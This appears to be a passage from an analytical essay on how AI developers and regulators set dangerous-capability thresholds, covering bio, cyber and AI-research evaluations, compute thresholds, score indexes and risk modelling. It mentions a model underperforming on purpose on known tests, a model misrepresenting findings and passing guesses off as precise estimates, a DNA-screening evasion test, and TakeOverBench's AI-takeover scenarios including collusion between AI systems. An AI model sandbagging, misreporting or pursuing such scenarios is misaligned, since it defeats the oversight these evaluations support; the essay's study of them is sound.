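| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed for novel ones | No threshold in the policy | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or helps double the pace of AI progress |
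| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make highly dangerous new ones, or does the whole job alone | Critical: attacks many well-protected systems through unknown flaws without human guidance | High: as useful as a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research |

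No entry names a test or a passing score, but the wording affects which tests matter. A model could cross CB-1 mainly by knowing and explaining things, so knowledge benchmarks and uplift studies are informative. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking requires a model to work without guidance, which only an agentic test can show. For AI research, a company can also look at its own rate of progress. Google DeepMind uses this evidence because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

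Google DeepMind comes closest to a numerical trigger. It sets an alert threshold for each of its critical levels, which can draw on test results and expert assessments. When a model reaches it, staff assess the model more closely and write a response plan. The plan usually means stronger safeguards, but staff may instead reset the alert threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level. The company's framework gives no numbers for these thresholds, so outsiders can't use a published score to check whether a model should have reached one. Google DeepMind also acknowledges in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

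Anthropic's threshold for AI research combines a number with judgement. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, though not necessarily all of it. METR's central estimate from November, a pace about twice as fast as before, is therefore right at the threshold. Whether the threshold has been met depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline.

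### What happened to the fixed tests?

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to a set of automatic triggers. Anthropic describes its principle as "if-then", meaning that the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

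In October 2024 Anthropic loosened its testing rules. It had previously specified its evaluations in advance, along with details such as a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. It replaced the fixed tests with a written argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

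The same revision weakened a trigger based on autonomy. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could replicate and adapt by itself would have automatically required stricter safeguards. After the revision, such a model would only prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify those safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. It now commits to delaying highly capable models if it has a significant lead over competitors but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic falls short of their standard. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

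Anthropic also now relies much less on agentic tests in its decisions about AI research. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of the company's automated research tasks, so Anthropic did not run those tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Instead, it relied mainly on measures of the company's overall progress and on its staff's experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

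### Known weapons but not novel ones

In biology, Anthropic still combines knowledge benchmarks, agentic tests and studies with people. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes that the model may have crossed CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but has not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users, and the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with tighter safeguards.

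| Evidence | Kind | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Knowledge | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 | CB-1 |
| Two long virology tasks | Agentic | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable | CB-1 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Agentic | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | CB-1 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Agentic | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | CB-2 |
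| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Agentic | Better than a standard protein model | CB-2 |
| Expert red teaming in biology | Human | Median of 2 on a 0–4 uplift scale | Both |
| Crop-protection exercise | Human | General biologists nearly matched specialists | CB-2 |

On CB-1, the knowledge test and the long agentic tasks gave consistent results. The VCT score was more than two and a half times the expert average, and the scores on both virology tasks were above the 0.80 mark, one of them by only 0.01. The screening result was much weaker, but Anthropic gives it little weight because the grader can reject valid designs and accept some that wouldn't work. Anthropic plans to retire that test.

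Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. The current safeguards include filters that check requests in real time, controls on who can get an exemption, rewards for finding ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

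The automated evidence on CB-2 was also strong. In the RNA test, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives sequences with scores from an unfamiliar experiment and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. The data are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. One of the model's eight attempts beat the best human at prediction, and Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the US labour market on this kind of task. But it considers such skills necessary, not sufficient, for designing a new biological agent.

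Experts' findings from working with the model tipped the decision. They rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

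The reviewers found that the model proposed overoptimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented earlier findings and rarely had new ideas. It gave precise estimates that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge it often caught its errors, but others carried them forward. Anthropic considered these weaknesses disqualifying, because CB-2 requires a model to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

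The crop-protection exercise gave some evidence in the other direction. Biologists with doctorates and experts in using language models worked together for 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to an engineered disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, the exercise had only five teams and none worked without the model, so it can't measure how much the model contributed.

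The CB-2 verdict is reasonable on this evidence, but it depends heavily on a few people. Most of them used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, where Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced. The reviews that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 may therefore understate what the released model can do. The RNA test's limit of one million tokens could also have lowered the model's score, as small budgets did in AISI's study. METR tested the model's AI research abilities, but the system card includes no comparable independent verdict on CB-2.

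These doubts matter less because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It restricted more dual-use biology research on Mythos 5.1 than on Claude Opus 5, for which it had reached the same verdict on both thresholds in July. The policy's main response to CB-2 is to extend existing protections to more uses, so these restrictions are already a step in that direction.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

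On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on September 1, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and released the model two days later.

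According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, a model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, or by planning complete attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

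OpenAI drew on public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop exploits. A perfect score is strong evidence that the model can write working attacks, but it can't show how much harder the targets could get before the model failed. Someone still had to judge whether success on the benchmarks would carry over to many well-protected systems, so experts supplied evidence that the automated tests could not, as in Anthropic's biology decision.

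The classification changed how OpenAI protected and released Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved versions and monitored its tool use. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It released the rest of the model broadly, even though Astra had reached the highest threshold.

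The burden of proof matters as much as the evidence in these decisions. OpenAI began acting on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and Anthropic applies the same caution to CB-1. For CB-2, however, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, despite some uncertainty.

A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose p is the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C is the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model, and L is the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards work, they are worth applying when

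> p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

If failing to act when a model has crossed the threshold would do ten times as much harm as acting when it hasn't, a company should act once the probability that the model has crossed it exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A company that waited until the model had probably crossed the threshold would act much too late.

### What the law asks for

GovAI notes that voluntary company policies served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

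The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. It covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its examples of suitable methods include question sets, task-based evaluations, red teaming and human uplift studies. Developers choose among them according to the model and the risk.

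The code asks developers to match the elicitation effort of realistic attackers and to use scaffolds and tools similar to the ones people will use with the model. It doesn't require agentic tests by name, but a developer that sells a capable agent would struggle to meet this standard with question sets alone. Companies that sign the code must also bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and define their own measurable risk tiers.

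SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to hire outside evaluators or run any particular test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows the same approach, and neither law specifically requires agentic tests.

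California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A company that promises agentic tests in its framework has to run them, while a company that promises only to consider all relevant evidence has much more freedom. The threat of a penalty makes specific promises more valuable to the public but gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

### 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. California's law covers models above 10²⁶, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

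For a typical language model, a standard approximation is

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the European threshold. A model half that size trained on the same text would fall below it.

Lawmakers have good reasons to use a training-compute threshold. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, it takes almost no work to calculate, and a model can't change it by refusing or deliberately failing a test. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, so the threshold identifies the developers whose models are most likely to need thorough testing.

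But compute is a poor measure of hazardous knowledge. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data and still use as much compute. Further training uses more compute but can remove dangerous knowledge about weapons, as the WMDP paper showed with a small model.

Training compute is also a poor measure of autonomy, because a larger token budget or a better scaffold can greatly increase what an agent completes without any change in training compute.

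A fixed compute threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Anthropic gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. The European Commission can partly correct for this by designating models below the threshold. Compute is therefore useful for deciding who has to test, but it can't replace the tests.

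### Who checks the judgement?

The best argument for judgement over a fixed rule is that individual tests can be wrong in ways the rule would not account for. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run VCT, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. A threshold of 0.57 would have flagged Opus 5 before the update and Mythos 5 after it, although neither model had changed. An automatic rule tied to the screening test would have cleared Mythos 5.1 based on a result that Anthropic distrusts.

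People can discount a faulty test and consider evidence that no score captures, such as an expert's discovery that a plan contains a serious error. They can also respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its rules.

The main problem is that the developer that profits from releasing a model also decides whether it is dangerous. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on its regular risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive that decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

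Outsiders often lack the information to dispute a developer's conclusions. Anthropic removed many of its measures of AI-driven acceleration from the public version of its August risk report, so readers can't check an important part of the case that its models are below the AI research threshold. It also revised that threshold in April and July 2026, and the CB-2 threshold in May. Anthropic explains each change publicly, and some are clearly clarifications. Still, a company that can rewrite a threshold shortly before judging a model against it has more room to reach a convenient conclusion.

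External review could help, but Anthropic partly controls when its policy requires one. A full review is required only if a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be above the AI research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below the threshold, it can avoid the review that might have exposed the mistake. The Trust can request a review in other cases, which is a useful protection. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements if they don't reveal confidential information.

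A fixed score is much easier to check and harder for a company under commercial pressure to explain away. But a developer could train a model to do badly on one known test, or choose a test that its models are unlikely to pass. A score that was alarming one year may be ordinary two years later, as happened with the expert average on VCT.

Companies could avoid the worst problems of both approaches by using fixed scores to trigger an outside review rather than to determine a model's risk level. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this, but its own staff conduct the assessment and decide whether to involve outsiders. If Anthropic had promised an independent review of any model that scored above 0.80 on both long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 would have received one. Anthropic's staff could still have argued that the model was below CB-2, but someone outside the company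 would have examined the expert ratings behind that conclusion. Such a rule would cause some unnecessary reviews, but missing a dangerous model would be much worse.

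## Could one index combine knowledge and autonomy?

A policy that uses a fixed score to trigger an outside review must specify which score to use. Developers report dozens, and the same model can look alarming on some and harmless on others. A single index of hazardous knowledge and autonomy would give regulators one number to watch. Evaluators could calculate it in many ways, but each relies on an assumption about how a model would cause harm.

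### What a policy needs from a number

An index has to meet five requirements before a policy can rely on it:

- Someone sets the tests and the threshold before anyone sees the results.
- The index rises smoothly as models improve, which gives warning before they reach the threshold.
- Outsiders can check the result.
- Developers can't easily change the result without changing what the model can do.
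- The threshold corresponds to a particular threat.

In 2024, METR set out several of these aims in an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out substantial harmful tasks by itself. It wanted a measure that people could specify in advance and an external evaluator could audit. It also wanted the measure to be continuous and "evenly-spaced", so that developers could forecast it and describe how far a model was from a threshold.

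METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level is four times as long as the one before, up to 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator works out the agent's average success rate at each level, adds up the seven rates to get a total L, and converts it into hours:

> H = 4ᴸ / 60

One of METR's hypothetical agents completes nearly all the short tasks, half of those that take one to four hours, and very few longer ones. Its completion rates across the levels add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Because every level has the same weight, METR could add tasks to a level without changing an agent's expected score. METR decided against using a maximum as the score because one memorised task could raise it.

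Another hypothetical agent fails 30% of the tasks that take about 4 to 15 minutes but completes 20% of the month-long ones. Its total score is 3.7 and its time horizon is 2.8 hours, so it outscores the steadier agent. METR told evaluators to treat such a pattern as a red flag and the score as misleading. So even an average that covers only autonomy can hide an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses.

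METR deliberately left knowledge out of its protocol. It warned that the protocol would miss a model whose advice let many more people create a pandemic, and it wanted other tests for that danger. It also hoped to replace the protocol's single score with separate ones for different abilities, such as social engineering and software development.

As a very cautious starting point, METR suggested that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. No leading model would now fall below that threshold. On METR's later measure, which it calculates differently, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached one hour. METR expected that crossing the threshold would often be a reason to pause and build better tests, but it warned that a developer under commercial pressure could design those tests to produce the result it wanted.

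Outsiders can't tell how close a model came to crossing a threshold unless it was set in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. But he complained that the numbers keep rising and Anthropic hasn't made clear how high they would have to be to cross it.

### Two models and four rules

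Suppose model X scores 0.9 on a test of hazardous knowledge and 0.3 on a test of autonomy, while model Y scores 0.6 on both. Four simple rules for combining the scores disagree about which model is more dangerous:

| Rule | X | Y | Threat model that would justify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | Many separate jobs, half of which need knowledge and half autonomy |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | An agent working alone, limited by its weaker ability |
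| Product | 0.27 | 0.36 | An attack with two stages, one for each ability |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | Two kinds of attacker, each of whom needs only one ability |

Averaging the knowledge and autonomy scores makes sense if the harm from each ability adds up. For example, a criminal group might give each of two models, X and Y, 100 jobs, 50 that need only a correct answer and 50 that an agent must finish alone. X succeeds at 45 of the first kind and 15 of the second, while Y succeeds at 30 of each. If each success does the same damage, the models are equally dangerous, because both complete 60 jobs.

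The minimum suits an agent that has to do a whole project by itself and can't use strength in one ability to make up for weakness in the other. In practice, an agent can sometimes compensate, for example by looking up a fact it doesn't know, and then the minimum understates what the agent can do.

Multiplying a model's knowledge score by its autonomy score gives the chance that a two-stage attack succeeds, if the first stage depends only on knowledge and the second only on autonomy. The stages must also be independent, and both scores must be success rates. ABC-Bench scores are not success rates because they include partial credit.

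The maximum is right when either ability alone is enough to make a model dangerous. X is more dangerous in the hands of a trained biologist who may need only one piece of expert advice. Y is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who has the knowledge and wants an agent to do the work. A regulator who chose the minimum because it sounded strict would give X a score of 0.3 and overlook how much it could help the biologist.

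Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a threat model. The rule also affects how much the index rises when a model improves. If X's autonomy rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the minimum would rise by 0.10, the product by 0.09 and the average by 0.05, while the maximum would not change. The minimum and the product are also easier to game, because a developer can keep them low by making its model do badly on only one of the two tests.

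All four rules are closely related. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For two scores k and a, the formula is

> ((kᵖ + aᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average of k and a. At lower values of p, strengths offset weaknesses less. At p = 0, mathematicians define it as the square root of k × a, which ranks models in the same order as the product. The result approaches the smaller of k and a as p falls without limit, and the larger as p rises without limit.

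The choice of p can affect a score more than the difference between two generations of models. Fourati applied the formula to ratings of GPT-5 in ten areas of human intelligence, one of which, storing long-term memories, was rated zero. GPT-5 gets 58% with the ordinary average, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. The score at p = 0 is above zero only because Fourati replaced the zero rating with a tiny positive number.

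Fourati proposes averaging the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. This average may be a reasonable summary of general intelligence, but it doesn't solve the problem for dangerous capabilities, because someone still has to choose the range of p and the result no longer matches any particular threat.

The rankings these rules produce also depend on how hard the tests are. Suppose evaluators switch to a harder knowledge test, on which X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.2. The minimum is now 0.3 for X and 0.2 for Y, and the product is 0.18 for X and 0.12 for Y. Both rules now rank X as more dangerous, although neither model has changed.

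### How does item response theory separate ability from difficulty?

Item response theory corrects for the difficulty of a test by estimating it together with the ability of whoever takes the test. It comes from educational testing, where it usually deals with single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole AI benchmarks with this formula:

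> score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it. Ho and colleagues infer each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

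The formula explains what happened to X and Y on the harder test. If α is 1 and the original knowledge test has a difficulty of 0, X's score of 0.9 and Y's score of 0.6 correspond to capabilities of about 2.2 and 0.4. A test with a difficulty of 1.8 would then give X a score of σ(0.4) ≈ 0.6 and Y a score of σ(−1.4) ≈ 0.2. The capability gap between the models is 1.8 units on both tests.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. It can therefore track progress from easy old tests to hard new ones, which is useful for a policy that has to outlast any single test.

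The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes the scale of the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 140 is therefore halfway between those two, but you can't tell from that number alone how dangerous it is.

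Anthropic used an index of this kind when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method has several weaknesses as a signal of dangerous capability:

- **It lets strengths offset weaknesses.** Each model gets a single capability value, so if half the benchmarks tested knowledge and half autonomy, X and Y could end up close together. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. A model that excelled only at designing pathogens could look unremarkable.
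- **Its weights have nothing to do with harm.** Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A field can therefore count for more just because researchers have written more tests for it.
- **It can change after a decision.** Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores haven't changed. A model just below a threshold could end up above it.
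- **Developers can optimise for the benchmarks.** Epoch AI reduces one form of bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, since developers may report only their best scores. But this doesn't stop a company from training its model to do well on public benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with realistic noise, it detected within two or three months that the pace had doubled, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. The researchers recommend using it to decide what to investigate further, which is sensible given how often it raises false alarms.

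An index limited to one field relates more closely to a threat than a general one does. Epoch AI built one for hacking. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop a way to exploit it, and most of the benchmarks in the index measure the second skill. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark that tests whether AI can find weaknesses in source code.

That gap matters less if AI systems already find weaknesses more easily than they exploit them. Epoch AI concludes that AI systems were very good at finding weaknesses before Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used that model, it found only one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. If exploitation is the weaker skill, an index that tracks it comes close to applying the minimum rule. But evaluators should check which skill is weaker for each new model, because that could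 change.

### Four abilities instead of one

In 2026, researchers proposed a version of the index with four axes, which describes each model by four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, which set how much each ability counts towards its score:

> score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the model's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty, and g is the score from random guessing.

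The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | Older quizzes that models have mostly saturated |

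Two of these axes correspond fairly well to knowledge and autonomy. The model also places people on the same scale, from average members of the public to committees of experts. The best AI models score above every human group on scientific knowledge, but by the summer of 2026 they had only about reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities, a difference that one overall number would hide. The four-axis version also predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version.

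The main drawback of estimating four abilities is that it requires much more data. The researchers had scores for only about 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. The average test-taker had about six scores, which is very few for estimating four abilities.

With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. To make the runs agree, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second is awkward for a safety policy because it assumes part of what evaluators want to find out about a new model. Strong data can outweigh it, but new models often have the least data.

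Even with both assumptions, the human groups are considerably lower on the agentic axis in four of the ten runs, where AI models are close to passing every human group. The comparison with people is therefore least certain on the axis that measures autonomy.

Four axes do not remove the need for a combination rule, because anyone who wants to make a decision from the four numbers still has to say which combinations are dangerous. The formula also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one within a benchmark. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

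### TakeOverBench: from capabilities to scenarios

Evaluators could instead publish a profile of separate scores and state which combinations would enable a particular harm. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards an AI takeover, does roughly this. Two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it in January 2026. They assign public benchmarks to the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, and then link those capabilities to four scenarios:

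| How AI takes over | Capabilities required |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Seven, including cyber-offence and self-proliferation |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Six, including situational awareness and long-horizon planning |
| Collusion between AI systems in powerful positions | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy |
| Self-improvement | AI development |

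According to TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, such a takeover becomes possible once AI systems have all the capabilities on its list. This is the minimum rule, since the weakest required capability decides whether the scenario is possible. Any one scenario would be enough for a takeover, so the maximum rule applies across scenarios. Taken literally, the website's logic is

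> danger = the highest, over all scenarios, of the lowest score each scenario requires

The list of scenarios can therefore matter more than the scores. If the only scenario requires both knowledge and autonomy, X gets 0.3 and Y gets 0.6. If we add a scenario in which a trained biologist needs only knowledge, X rises to 0.9 and ranks as the more dangerous model. The two groups did not derive their list from a formula, and they acknowledge that some experts may disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

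TakeOverBench shows its reasoning, so a reader who rejects one scenario can ignore it and still use the others, which isn't possible with a single index. The website also shows the number of months since each benchmark's last update. When *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) announced the project, nobody had run RepliBench for almost a year.

But the website doesn't provide a signal that could trigger action under a policy. Otto admits that nobody knows exactly at what level each capability becomes dangerous, and that people don't always know how to measure that level with benchmarks. Some of the links between benchmarks and dangerous capabilities are also weak. For example, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* uses ChemBench to represent the ability to develop chemical weapons, although a chemistry test provides little evidence of whether an agent could complete such a project.

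### Does a threshold need natural units?

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores can rank models but not measure the gaps between them. This objection applies to indexes too. Capability has no natural unit like the kilogram, and nobody has shown that a 10-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index always represents the same improvement.

The spacing on that index comes largely from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. If α is 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. With a straight line, the first rise would count about 1.5 times as much as the second. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits their data about as well, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

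New benchmarks can distort the scale too. Researchers tend to design tests that distinguish between the best current models, so the tests change along with the models. The index rose faster from 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason step by step. Researchers also released many new tests of reasoning around then, which may explain part of the acceleration.

Time horizons have a real unit, but that doesn't make them proportional to capability. After its March correction, METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, the 426-minute step between those two releases would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

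This undermines METR's aim of an evenly spaced measure and any promise to stay, say, 10 points below a threshold. It is also a serious problem for combination rules. Suppose evaluators square the knowledge scores, which keeps every model in the same order. X's knowledge becomes 0.81 and Y's 0.36, while their autonomy scores stay at 0.3 and 0.6:

| Rule | X and Y before | X and Y after squaring knowledge |
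|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.56 and 0.48 |
| Product | 0.27 and 0.36 | 0.24 and 0.22 |

X now leads under both rules only because the evaluators changed the scale. If two scales can be trusted only to rank models, adding or multiplying their scores has no firm basis.

A capability threshold needs a stable order, in which more dangerous models score higher, and one calibrated point, where other evidence shows what the score means. The scale does not have to be evenly spaced. An early thermometer with uneven degrees could still show when water would freeze, provided its maker had marked the freezing point correctly.

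This reply works best if a policy keeps the two scales separate. For example, the policy could require safeguards when a model scores at least 0.5 on knowledge and at least 0.5 on autonomy. If the knowledge scores were squared, the knowledge threshold would become 0.25, and every model would stay on the same side of it. The policy would combine two yes-or-no answers, so the two scales would not need a common unit.

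But neither condition is easy to meet. Adding many coding benchmarks to an index can move a strong coding model ahead of its rivals, so a regulator would have to freeze the tests and the scoring method. Any later version would need to be compared with the old one, preferably by someone outside the company.

Calibration is even harder, because AI has few fixed reference points like the freezing point of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but neither marks a known level of danger. To calibrate a knowledge threshold, researchers could give similar groups of people models with different scores and find the score at which the help becomes substantial. The 2025 trial with novices did not make this comparison. To calibrate an autonomy threshold, researchers could run agents with different scores against a defended network. Either calibration would apply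 only to the people, tools and defences in the study.

If researchers could calibrate both scales, a policy could set a separate threshold for each threat. It might require safeguards at a knowledge score of 0.8 for the threat of a trained biologist who needs advice. For the threat of an agent working alone, it might require them when the knowledge and autonomy scores both reach 0.5. X would cross the first threshold and need filters on hazardous advice. Y would cross the second and need limits on its tools and monitoring that can stop it during a task. The developer could not tell which safeguards to use from the average score, which is 0.6 for both models.

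## Can test scores be converted into estimates of harm?

Even with a separate threshold for each threat, a government wouldn't know how much harm a model is likely to cause. Researchers can try to estimate this by modelling an attack step by step, using each test score as evidence about one part of the attack. The result is the expected harm, usually in dollars per year. A knowledge score can then matter a lot in one attack and very little in another, which isn't possible when a fixed rule combines it with an autonomy score.

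### From a scenario to a yearly cost

The research organisation SaferAI has developed this approach in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that people can estimate, including the chance of success at each step.
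3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who don't use AI, mainly from statistics and past incidents.
4. Pick a risk indicator for each quantity, which is a measurement, such as a test score, that gives evidence about it.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as its indicator rises.
6. Run simulations that combine the estimates into a range for total harm.

For a cyberattack, the basic calculation is

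> expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the fifth step, experts imagine that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, the chance that criminals with full access to this model could write working malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and can revise them, but they don't have to agree.

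The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and combines them. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are. A regulator could compare the result with a limit on acceptable harm, as in aviation, where US rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

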